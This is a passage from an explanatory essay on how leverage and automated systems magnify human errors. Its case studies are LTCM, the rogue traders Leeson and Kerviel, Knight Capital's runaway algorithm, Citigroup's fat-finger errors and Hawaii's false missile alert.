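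People don't notice errors at such a steady rate, so these figures are only illustrative. The same technology could also speed up discovery by running automatic checks. But if the payment system gets faster and the people watching it don't, the two effects multiply.

Once almost every error gets through, shortening the time to catch them adds few more. But if an error repeats until someone stops it, its reach keeps growing as the system gets faster. If it takes ten minutes to find the off switch, a system that sends ten bad orders a minute will send 100, and one that sends 10,000 a minute will send 100,000. The broker Knight Capital had this problem in 2012.

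Debt also leaves less time to correct a mistake. An investor who owns shares outright can wait years for a recovery or reconsider the decision, while a trader who gets a margin call may have to find the money the same day.

### Long-Term Capital Management

In 1998 several of these effects hit Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund. Hedge funds are private investment pools, mostly for wealthy people and institutions. LTCM had no rogue trader, and its partners included some of the most respected people in financial economics. One was Robert Merton, whom *Leverage efficiency* (2011) credits with deriving in 1969 the formula for the best leverage.

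Many of LTCM's trades were bets that two related prices would move closer together. It might buy a bond that looked slightly cheap, sell a similar one that looked slightly expensive, and wait for the gap to close. Such gaps are small, so a fund has to borrow heavily to make much money from them.

*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the official account by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, puts the returns of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) at about 40% a year after fees in 1995 and 1996, and just under 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997, LTCM paid $2.7 billion back to its investors. This reduced its capital to $4.8 billion, but it apparently kept its positions as large as before. Its leverage was then 28, compared with about 18 if it had kept the money.

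On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and declared a moratorium on debt payments. Investors around the world sold risky or hard-to-trade assets and bought the safest bonds, so the gaps LTCM expected to narrow got wider. LTCM had already lost $0.7 billion that year. In August it lost another $1.8 billion, which left it with $2.3 billion.

LTCM's losses for the year equaled about 2% of its assets but more than half of its capital. At the end of August, the fund still held over $125 billion of assets, about 54 times its remaining capital. The President's Working Group gives a lower ratio of over 25 because it divides by LTCM's January capital.

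LTCM relied on models based on three assumptions, all of which failed at the same time. The first was that price gaps would not widen much further, or for much longer, than they had in the calmer period the data came from. The second was that losses in different markets would be largely unrelated. The third was that LTCM could reduce its positions quickly without making its losses worse.

How much a fund can safely borrow depends heavily on the second assumption. If ten equally risky trades are unrelated, their combined variance is ten times that of a single trade. If they always move together, it is 100 times, so the best leverage is only a tenth as high. Even a correlation of 0.3 between the trades would cut the best leverage by almost three quarters. LTCM traded on many continents and in many kinds of security, but most of its trades depended on investors becoming less nervous.

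LTCM's size undermined the third assumption. Several of its futures positions made up more than 5% of all outstanding contracts in their markets, and a few well over 10%. A small fund can usually assume its own sales won't move the price, but LTCM couldn't, and its models underestimated how much its positions affected the market.

In September LTCM lost more money and struggled to sell its positions. Lenders who had been flexible began to insist on their terms, and many demanded as much collateral as they could get. Some wanted to value the positions at what they would fetch in a hurried sale, which is roughly how a margin spiral begins. By 21 September the fund was so short of cash that one more bad market move could have led to a default two days later.

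On 23 September, fourteen of the firms that traded with LTCM agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks and encouraged the deal but put in no money. LTCM had estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest trading partners between $3 billion and $5 billion in total, more than the capital the fund had left at the end of August. The Working Group also feared that a rush to sell would hurt firms that had never dealt with LTCM.

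Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) borrowed against securities from about 75 firms and traded derivatives with about 50. Many of these firms limited their own dealings with the fund, but none effectively restrained the growth of its overall positions. LTCM told them little, and they accepted this because of its partners' reputation and the profits they hoped to make from its business.

More information might not have been enough. LTCM maintained that its fund was about as risky as owning the S&P 500 without borrowing, and the Working Group thinks creditors may have believed this or had models that gave similar results. If so, their reviews weren't an independent check on LTCM's claim.

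LTCM's choice of leverage, not just bad luck, turned an ordinary mistake into a near-default. The mistake was ordinary because many firms used similar models. Others also suffered losses far beyond what they had thought likely, but most didn't come close to default. The Working Group acknowledges that some of the problem is visible only in retrospect. If LTCM had kept the $2.7 billion it paid out, its losses up to the end of August would have taken a third of its capital instead of more than half. The payout required no new opinion about the market, only confidence that the fund wouldn't need the money.

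### When borrowing makes sense

A firm can be highly leveraged without being reckless. At the end of 1998, the five largest American investment banks averaged leverage of 27, about the same as LTCM a year earlier, and the five largest commercial banks averaged almost 14. Banks have other income and more sources of funding, so they may be better able to withstand a bad month. The risk also depends on what a firm owns, since a portfolio of short-term government bonds can support far more debt than a portfolio of shares.

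Many households borrow heavily. A family that buys a house with a 20% deposit has leverage of five. But mortgage lenders don't normally demand more cash when house prices fall, so a family that keeps up its payments can usually wait for prices to recover.

Borrowing can also benefit people who don't borrow. The President's Working Group notes that leveraged investors take on risks that more cautious people want to get rid of, and that they make it easier for others to trade and get credit. Most of the hedge funds that reported to the regulator had leverage below two.

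Under the growth formula, growth is often highest with some borrowing. Thorp's rough figures for the S&P 500 are an average return of 11%, a volatility of 15% and an interest rate of 6%. With these figures, growth peaks at 11.6% a year with leverage of 2.2, compared with 9.9% without borrowing. Over 30 years, that difference would make the typical borrower about 1.7 times as rich as the typical non-borrower.

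However, this assumes that investors can borrow at the same rate as the government. If they pay 8% instead of 6%, the best leverage falls to 1.33 and growth to 10.0%, so borrowing adds hardly anything. Because estimates of the edge tend to be too high, Thorp recommends using between half and all of the leverage the formula suggests. An investor who uses half gives up about a quarter of the extra growth if the estimate is right. If the true edge is half the estimate, half the suggested leverage is the best amount, and the full amount would do no better than cash.

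## How did single traders at Barings and Société Générale lose so much?

Nick Leeson at Barings and Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale made their bets without permission and lied about them for years, whereas Long-Term Capital Management's partners had their firm's approval. Theirs are probably the best-known cases of one employee losing a fortune, but they are easy to dismiss as crimes that have no bearing on ordinary error.

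### Leeson's two jobs

Barings was a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. On 1 July 1992 its new subsidiary in Singapore began trading on SIMEX, the local futures exchange, with Leeson as general manager and head trader. He also ran the back office, which records trades and checks them against the exchange's figures. Brown and Steenbeek write in *Doubling*, a study of his trading, that Barings saw no need to separate the two jobs because it expected Leeson's team only to carry out orders from elsewhere in the group.

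Leeson's main authorised business later became "switching". Futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of large Japanese companies, traded in both Singapore and Osaka at slightly different prices. His job was to buy on the cheaper exchange, sell the same amount on the more expensive one, and wait for the gap to close. If the Nikkei moved, a loss on one exchange would cancel a gain on the other. The business should have been fairly safe and not very profitable.

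On 3 July 1992 Leeson opened account 88888, which he described as an error account. Brokers use such accounts for small trading mistakes and clear them every day. Around 8 July he had the software changed so that the account no longer appeared in the daily reports to London. Leeson's memoir, *Rogue Trader*, traces the hidden losses to an ordinary slip by a colleague, who sold 20 contracts that a client had wanted to buy. The inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister didn't accept that the account was only for errors, because Leeson put so many trades through it in its first month.

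The official British inquiry's report, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), compares the profits that Leeson reported with his actual results. The case study *Not Just One Man* reproduces this comparison. The last column compares the running total with the bank's capital at the end of 1994, which was about £350 million according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

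| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss | Total loss so far | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million | 7% |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million | 59% |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million | 236% |

Barings might still have survived if the losses had been discovered at the end of 1994, but two months later it had no chance. Closing the remaining positions raised the total loss to £927 million.

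Leeson made losses look like profits by trading between two Barings accounts. He bought for account 88888 and sold for the switching account at the market price, then had his back-office staff record a different price. On 26 January 1995, for example, he moved 16,276 contracts this way at 18,210, but the books showed an average price of 18,378. This added about ¥1.4 billion (roughly £9 million) of profit to the switching account, which London was watching, and an equal loss to account 88888, which it wasn't.

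### The bet on the Nikkei

From 1993 Leeson sold options on the Nikkei, mostly in pairs called straddles. The buyer of a straddle gains if the index ends up far from an agreed level, in either direction. The seller collects a fee at the start, keeps all of it if the index ends at that level, and faces unlimited losses if it doesn't. Most of Leeson's straddles had agreed levels between 18,500 and 20,000, so he needed the index to stay roughly where it was. The fees also helped him pay the margin on his other positions.

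An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995. The Nikkei stood at 19,350 that day and ended the week at 18,950. Leeson could have limited the damage to his options by selling futures, a position that gains when the index falls. Instead, on Friday 20 January he bought 10,814 contracts, which meant he would lose even more if the index fell further. On Monday it dropped by 1,000 points. By 27 January he held about 27,000 contracts, and by 22 February almost 61,000.

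His Nikkei futures were then worth about $7 billion, while Barings had capital of about $615 million. A 9% fall in the Nikkei would have wiped out the bank even without his other losses. He had also bet about $20 billion on Japanese interest rates rising, but this was less dangerous than a bet of that size on shares, because bond prices usually move much less.

Nobody knows for certain why Leeson bought on 20 January. *Not Just One Man* leaves open whether he thought the market had overreacted to the earthquake or was trying to hold the index up to protect his options. The British inquiry couldn't determine his motives either, and he declined to cooperate with it.

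### Evidence that Leeson doubled his bets

A gambler who doubles the bet after each loss stakes €10, then €20, then €40, and so on. The first win recovers all the losses and leaves a profit of €10. But after ten losses in a row, the gambler is down €10,230 and has to stake another €10,240, still for a profit of €10.

Brown and Steenbeek looked for signs of this strategy in the exchange's trading records. If one very large trader was buying more after losses, trading should have risen after days that were bad for his positions but not after good ones. Trading followed this pattern from November 1994 until the collapse. For each percentage point the market moved against Leeson, about 4,400 more Nikkei contracts were traded on SIMEX the next day, in a market that averaged between 20,000 and 35,000 a day. There was no significant relationship after good days, and between July and October 1994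 there was none after good or bad days.

This test is indirect because the records don't show who traded. Bad days also explained only about 9% of the variation in trading. Brown and Steenbeek found no such pattern in Japanese government bond futures, even though Leeson eventually held over 80% of the outstanding contracts for the main delivery months.

Leeson's positions are better evidence. The Singapore inspectors published them for each day of the final month, and they grew as his losses grew. He sold only modest amounts, and only when he was ahead. But a single month is a short record, and a trader buying to hold the market up would have traded in much the same way. The price of contracts in Singapore was less than one index point above the price in Osaka, on an index of around 18,000, so his buying barely raised prices on one exchange relative to the other. He may still have raised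 prices on both, because other traders would have closed any larger gap.

Leeson's memoir, if accurate, settles some of this doubt. He writes that in 1993 he "was determined to win back the losses" and risked more and more. That July a rising market turned a £6 million loss into a profit. He was relieved, but the following Monday he was using account 88888 again. He also recalls growing "increasingly sure" that doubling would pay off. If that is true, he was both chasing losses and overconfident, unlike the roulette players who raised their bets without becoming more confident.

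The recovery of July 1993 probably did Leeson more harm than good, because it made doubling his bets look like skill. Doubling usually works for a while, like the leveraged gambler's long run of small wins.

### Money from London

Leeson could hide his losses from London, but he still had to pay margin on them. He reduced the amount due by recording fictitious trades at the end of the day and reversing them the next morning. In one example from the Singapore inspectors, such an entry cut the number of contracts needing a deposit from 57,000 to 5,000. The rest of the money came mostly from London. Leeson justified his requests by explaining, correctly, that switching requires a deposit on both exchanges. He also claimed that SIMEX was demanding "advance margin calls" during the day, before clients in other time zones could pay.

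Barings in London paid the Singapore office's requests for money without trying to match them to any known trading position, the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament (Hansard, 1995, the parliamentary record). Managers generally seem to have thought they were lending to clients. That would have meant loans of more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million, yet the bank's credit committee never formally considered them. Just before the collapse, funding for the Singapore office reached twice the capital of the whole group.

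Leeson's apparent success made the payments easier to accept. His managers believed he had earned about half of the firm's profits in 1994 and proposed a bonus of $720,000. If a simple, low-risk trade made that much money, larger banks should have been doing it too. The Reserve Bank of Australia points out that the authorised business was good camouflage, because real switching would also have involved huge volumes and large deposits. But real switching wouldn't explain the profits, which the inquiry thought should have attracted close attention much earlier.

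Barings also had a clear warning. In August 1994 its internal auditors called Leeson's two jobs "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he give up four duties, including supervision of the back office. A regional manager told them that Leeson would do so immediately, but Leeson kept all four. The auditors also wanted an experienced person to run the back office, and senior managers replied that there wasn't enough work for a full-time risk manager.

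People outside the bank also missed the problem. The Singapore subsidiary's external auditor judged its controls satisfactory. In 1993 the Bank of England informally relaxed the rule that banks must give notice before committing more than 25% of their capital to a single exposure. It took almost two years to reimpose the limit, and the inquiry couldn't tell whether this delay contributed to the collapse.

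Barings had a long time to correct the problem, but its chance to do so ended very quickly. The Singapore inspectors judged that if the bank had stopped Leeson by the end of January 1995, it would have lost about a quarter of the eventual total and probably survived. In early February he had even recovered that year's losses. Then, over two weeks, every market he was betting on turned against him, and a quarter of the bank's eventual gross losses came on a single day. Barings failed to meet its margin calls on 23 February and went into administration three days later, and the Dutch group ING took it over. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* recounts that a Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison.

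### Kerviel's hidden positions

Société Générale did separate trading from settlement, so Kerviel had to deceive people he didn't manage. He traded turbo warrants, which let clients bet on shares or indexes largely with the bank's money. His job was to sell these products, offset the risk to the bank, and look for mispriced ones sold by competitors. His whole desk had a risk limit of €125 million.

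Kerviel started in July 2005 with a position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz, and by August 2006 his hidden positions had reached about €140 million. In January 2007 his manager resigned, and the bank didn't replace him until April. Kerviel himself approved the March earnings of his main trading book. His hidden bet on a fall in German shares grew from €850 million in late January to €5.6 billion by the end of March, and to more than €30 billion in July. He closed it, built another of similar size in the autumn, and closed that too. By 31 December he held no hidden index positions and had made about €1.5 billion.

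Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he bet €49 billion on a rise. That was about 390 times his desk's limit.

Kerviel entered fictitious trades that offset his real ones, so the bank's systems showed little risk. Sooner or later, somebody would ask the other party to confirm a fictitious trade and discover that it didn't exist. To delay this, Kerviel invented trades with a start date weeks away, which banks usually confirm only a few days beforehand, or trades with a subsidiary, which the bank checked once a month. He cancelled each trade before anyone asked for confirmation and entered a new one.

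He also had to hide his profits, because nobody could earn so much within the desk's limit. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. Both trades were fictitious, and together they created a false loss of €22.7 million. Société Générale's inspectors found 115 such pairs, along with nine false accounting entries and seven forged emails. The largest accounting entry, in January 2008, hid almost €1.5 billion.

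Kerviel declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, six times his 2006 figure. Of this, €25 million supposedly came from trading in competitors' warrants, but the inspectors could trace only about €3 million to that business. They found no sign that he had taken money from the bank, but he stood to gain through his bonus, which had been €60,000 for 2006. For 2007 he asked for €600,000 and the bank agreed to €300,000, according to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008).

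Société Générale discovered the position on 20 January 2008 and sold it over the next three days, at a loss of €6.4 billion, or the usual figure of €4.9 billion after subtracting Kerviel's 2007 profit. The €6.4 billion includes what the position had lost by 20 January and what it lost during the sale. Kerviel blamed the hurried sale for much of the loss. Selling so much so quickly may well have pushed prices down, but keeping the position would have left the whole bank at risk.

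### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors' final report of May 2008 lists 74 alerts, which were email exchanges in which the bank's control staff raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. The interim report of February had listed 75, but the inspectors then revised several entries. They linked 39 of the 74 alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not link the other 10 to it.

One anomaly, which staff noticed in May 2007, was a trade due to mature on a Saturday. In June other staff found differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's record of earnings and its subsidiary's. As their procedures required, they asked the operations department, which told them that someone had entered the wrong counterparty (the other party to a trade). They accepted this and didn't tell their superiors. The market-risk department raised 25 of the alerts but attributed them to recurring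 problems with recording trades.

Eurex, the exchange where Kerviel bought his German index futures, wrote to the bank twice in November 2007. In one question, it noted that he had bought 6,000 contracts worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours. The bank's compliance department passed Kerviel's explanation to his manager to verify, but the manager did not react.

The inspectors found only three cases in which control staff had failed to follow procedure. Most people did what their jobs required, which was usually to clear a discrepancy. Kerviel made this easy by promptly cancelling or correcting the trade. He also varied his methods, so he seldom had to explain himself to the same people. The volume of trades doubled within a year, and the department processing them was chronically short of staff.

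In early January 2008 Kerviel moved eight fictitious trades from the subsidiary to a small outside broker. On 7 January the bank's systems calculated a credit risk to that broker so large that staff suspected faulty data. An employee asked Kerviel about it the next day and later admitted that she hadn't understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the risk department closed the matter on 10 January.

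On 15 January, another department found the same eight trades while using data from 8 January to calculate how much capital the bank needed. Kerviel told a meeting on 17 January that the trades were really with a different bank, which made the capital problem much smaller, and the next day he forged an email to prove it. A manager then suggested telephoning someone he knew at that bank. The call, on Saturday 19 January, revealed that the trades didn't exist.

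Before the telephone call to the other bank, staff had mostly asked Kerviel or people who were repeating what he had told them. The call was an independent check because the person at the other bank had no reason to repeat his story. Staff could have made it on 8 January. If Kerviel bought at a steady pace, his position was then about €19 billion, and it grew by another €30 billion before they called.

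### Whose fault was it?

Kerviel admitted the hidden trades but maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money. The bank's inspectors concluded that neither his superiors nor his colleagues knew the size of his positions or how he hid them. They thought his trading assistant, who entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, might have known. On 31 December 2007 the assistant sent him an email with a profit of €1,464,129,513 in the subject line, close to the profit Kerviel was hiding. The inspectors couldn't question the assistant about it and left the matter to the courts.

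Kerviel's claim has some basis. The inspectors found that his managers had tolerated smaller unauthorised bets, opened and closed within the day, since 2004. In 2005 his manager caught him holding a €10 million position overnight and gave him only an informal reprimand. Tolerating small bets did not amount to approving one of €49 billion, but Kerviel could have learned from it that profits mattered more than limits.

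French courts convicted Jérôme Kerviel in 2010 and ordered him to repay Société Générale the whole €4.9 billion. In 2014 France's highest court upheld the conviction but overturned the damages, because the lower courts had not taken the bank's own faults into account. The courts did not accept that the bank had known of the fraud, but in 2016 the appeal court in Versailles held that the bank's many faults had played a major and decisive part in the scale of the loss, and cut the damages to €1 million.

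People disagreed about Barings in much the same way. The Independent reported that the governor of the Bank of England called Leeson's conduct "premeditated". The British inquiry blamed both his unauthorised trading and serious failures of control. Singapore's inspectors were harsher on the managers, saying they could have stayed ignorant of account 88888 only if they had "persistently shut themselves from the truth". Kane and DeTrask, two academics cited by Brown and Steenbeek, suggest that managers may have known about the bets and let them grow as the only hope of saving the bank. If this conjecture is right, the managers were chasing losses too.

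### Fraud or ordinary error?

Both traders committed fraud to conceal their trading, one by hiding an account from Barings for two and a half years and the other by forging emails at Société Générale. Neither case can therefore show that an honest error is enough to ruin a bank. Long-Term Capital Management is better evidence for that, because its partners came close to default without hiding an account.

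But lying about a position doesn't make it lose money. Kerviel lied throughout 2007 and ended the year €1.5 billion ahead. He lost the money in January 2008 because he was wrong about the market, which is an ordinary error. His lies let him exceed the limits that would have kept that error small.

They also made further risk-taking more attractive. Suppose a trader loses £23 million and reports it. The trader may lose their job, but the bank closes the position and the loss ends there. A trader who has hidden the same loss can't ask for help or stop trading without explaining where the money went. Winning it back may look like the only way out. The fraud and the loss-chasing reinforced each other, so it would be wrong to assign a fixed share of the £827 million to either.

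Leeson fits the description of a loss-chaser well, but Kerviel fits it only in part. Kerviel appears to have chased losses from late April to late June 2007, when his position grew to €28 billion while he recorded false gains averaging €138 million, presumably to cover real losses. But he made his largest bet just after a gain of €1.5 billion, when he held no hidden index positions and had nothing to win back. Overconfidence seems a more likely explanation for that bet, or perhaps the tendency, which researchers found among traders in Sydney, to gamble more freely with winnings.

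The strongest reason not to dismiss these cases as mere crimes is that everyone else was inattentive. At Société Générale, dozens of people, almost all of them following the rules, accepted poor explanations because they were busy, trusted a colleague, or thought the problem belonged to another department. Leverage magnified their mistakes too, since an employee who closed a query about Kerviel's trades could unknowingly leave billions of euros at risk.

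The managers at Barings are harder to excuse, although people often believe good news when their bonuses depend on it. The draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million and a bonus pool of the same size, so the managers had an incentive not to look too closely at where the money came from.

Two famous disasters can't show how common this kind of trading is. We know about Leeson and Kerviel because they lost so much, whereas a trader who doubles a losing bet, recovers the money and stops may never be discovered. Société Générale examined 315 other employees whose trades or profiles matched certain warning signs and found nobody else using Kerviel's methods. But it looked only for those methods, so it could have missed other kinds of hidden trading.

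### How much did leverage matter?

Société Générale lost several times as much money as Barings but survived because its trader's bets were smaller relative to the bank's capital. Kerviel's position was one and a half times Société Générale's capital, so a 13% loss on it cost the bank about a fifth of its capital. Leeson's Nikkei futures alone were about 11 times Barings' capital, so the same 13% loss on them would have cost Barings about one and a half times its capital.

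The British inquiry concluded that Barings collapsed because Leeson was able to trade without authority or detection, and the Reserve Bank of Australia agreed that the episode revealed more about poor controls than about futures and options. They are right that leverage alone wasn't enough to cause the collapse. If Leeson had really been switching, he would have held a matching position in Osaka, and the same contracts would have put little money at risk.

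But poor controls weren't enough either. Suppose Leeson had deceived London just as thoroughly, but had spent all the money it sent him, about £700 million, on Japanese shares. A 10% fall would have cost £70 million, or a fifth of the bank's capital. This would have been a scandal, but Barings would probably have survived.

Leverage also meant that the traders had to ask for much less money. To buy €49 billion of shares outright, Kerviel would have needed more cash than his bank's entire capital. With futures he needed only deposits, though even these grew large enough to notice. The bank had to add more than €500 million in cash to the deposits for its German futures only once in 2007, but five times between 1 and 18 January 2008. The staff who made the payments had to check that the broker's figures matched the bank's own, and the figures did match, but it was nobody's job to ask why the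 bank suddenly needed so much cash.

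## How far can one careless entry travel through automated systems?

In the four cases below, someone skipped a step, typed a number in the wrong box or misheard a message, and machines carried out the resulting instruction. Unlike Leeson and Kerviel, who had to lie to keep trading, nobody in these cases hid anything.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight updated this system for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the system's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*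 (2013) from the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Two much older decisions made the omission dangerous. The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, so nothing would stop it if it ran again. To switch on the new code in 2012, Knight's programmers reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, and on the eighth server that setting still started Power Peg.

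When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders set off Power Peg. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 for each customer order. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all the trades while the price moved by over 10%.

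From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. At the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

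Technology staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. They presumably suspected that code because it was new. But without it, those servers began running Power Peg as well.

The SEC thinks a double-check of the update could have prevented all of this. It also criticises Knight's response to an earlier accident. In October 2011 staff left test data in a system after a weekend exercise, and the system used the data to quote prices on Monday morning, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send bad orders.

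### A basket of shares in London

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. At about $7,684 a unit, this created 349 separate stock orders to sell a total of $444 billion of shares, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

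The trader checked the amount. The field the trader looked at normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index's price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, as someone selling $58 million would expect. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank's other British regulator, counts 65 of them as "hard" blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were "soft" blocks, which only work if people read them, and the trader overrode them all with one click. One soft block was meant to flag the size of the whole basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found. A final box showed the value of the remaining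 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

By then, the hard blocks had removed $248 billion. The bank's electronic trading system rejected another $7 billion of orders and later suspended $163 billion more. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. This probably limited the damage more than any warning did, since Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. That was 24 times the intended amount but 0.3% of the amount entered.

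The people monitoring for such errors didn't stop it. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader sent the basket. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders. It saw that European markets were falling, and called other trading desks and checked the newswires to find out why, but didn't connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

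The trader found the error at 09:07. A risk screen showed that the bank had sold $800 million more than it held, when it should have held over $1 billion more than it had sold. The gap was growing quickly. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order, and by the time it was cancelled, an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

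Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. The FCA says the same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. Citigroup loosened this limit from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident. Like Knight, Citigroup had already had a smaller accident, a mishandled order that cost it $2.7 million in 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority had been criticising the firm's controls since that year.

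### The $81 trillion credit

Two years later, in April 2024, Citigroup made a far larger error when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (The Irish Times, 2025) is a Financial Times report based on an internal account and people familiar with the event.

Four small payments to an account in Brazil had triggered a sanctions check. Citigroup cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the user had to delete. The employee didn't, and the colleague assigned to check the entry missed them too. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit went through. Citigroup reversed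 the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

*Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) points out that the sum was more than one and a half times the value of all the companies in the S&P 500. It was also about 540 times Citigroup's own market value. The bank maintains that nobody could have paid out that much, and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. It has an interest in saying so, but the first claim is hard to doubt. The error was between two of the bank's own ledgers, and another entry could cancel it.

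The error's huge size may even have helped. If the employee had left in three zeros instead of 15, the customer would have received about $280,000. The bank would have had a harder time spotting that amount in its balances, and the customer could have spent it much more easily.

Citigroup's most notorious payment error was much smaller than the 2024 credit. In 2020 the bank meant to send lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon $7.8 million in interest but wired them about $900 million, roughly 115 times the intended amount. The 2024 credit was about 290 billion times the intended amount. But the Revlon money went to outside creditors who were already fighting over the company's debt, and Lake reports that a two-year legal battle followed.

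Both the $81 trillion credit and the London sale happened when an employee had to use a fallback. In London, another tool the trader could have used to build the basket was unavailable that morning. Citigroup concluded from the $81 trillion credit that it should replace more manual work with automation. This may well be right for routine payments, but it would also leave staff with less practice at the manual procedures they still need when the automation fails.

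### The missile alert in Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, the state of Hawaii sent its population a false warning by phone, radio and television that a ballistic missile was on its way. The state told people to take shelter and said that this was not a drill.

Officials first said that an employee had picked the wrong item from a drop-down menu. DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* contrasts that explanation with later findings. The US communications regulator, the FCC, concluded that the employee chose the live alert on purpose. Its final report blamed a failure to hear or understand that the exercise was a test. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the report's finding that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real".

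*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation of the FCC staff's early findings, describes the sequence of events. At 8:05, during a change of shift, the night supervisor began an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message to three officers starting work. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it departed from the drill script by including the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer reported hearing that sentence and not the word "exercise". The day supervisor thought the drill was only for the night shift and wasn't there to supervise.

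When the officer selected the live alert, the software displayed the same confirmation prompt it used for tests: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer believed that a missile was coming and clicked "yes". This was a mistake in Reason's sense, not a slip. The officer meant to send the alert, so asking for confirmation couldn't prevent the error. Whoever put the wrong sentence into the recording was at least as careless as the officer.

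This account is in some doubt because the officer refused to be interviewed and gave only a written statement. In January the FCC's staff said they couldn't fully judge whether it was true, although the officer had correctly remembered the phrase "This is not a drill". The state's investigator, Oliveira (2018), took a harsher view of the officer in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, which reports colleagues' statements that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

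Requiring a second officer's approval would probably have stopped the alert, whether it was a slip or a mistake. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee on the FCC's behalf that the other officers had understood they were in an exercise. They had heard the same confusing recording, so they weren't a fully independent check, but they would have been good enough that morning.

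Phone companies and most broadcasters passed the alert on within seconds, and the system gave them no discretion to question or stop it. Hawaii has about 1.4 million residents and, on an average day, 200,000 visitors (Hara, 2018, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*), although some of them won't have received the message.

The officers discovered the error about a minute after sending the alert, when it sounded on one of their own phones. They cancelled it at 8:12, which prevented further transmissions but didn't notify the public. The agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20. The governor shared it four minutes later, and afterwards explained that he hadn't known his Twitter password. Calls from the public jammed the agency's phone lines. The agency also wrongly believed it had to consult the federal emergency agency before sending a correction. The correction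 reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

Most of this delay was avoidable. The agency had run through its checklist for sending a missile alert 26 times, but the checklist had no step for a false alarm. According to Oliveira, its planners had already seen the need for an "all clear" message, and writing one in the previous two months would have prevented the delay. The agency had also held six missile drills in the eight days before the alert. According to Civil Beat (2018), the FCC concluded that holding so many drills without proper safeguards had made a false alert more likely.

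A similar accident in Canada took even longer to correct. In January 2020 an emergency officer in Ontario sent a false alert about a nuclear power station, thinking they had switched from the live system to the training one. CJME reports that the officer realised the mistake immediately, but the supervisors weren't sure whether or how to send a correction. The correction went out 108 minutes after the alert, according to the Government of Ontario.

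### Size and reversibility

| Case | Reach | Time to detection | Could the effect be undone? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
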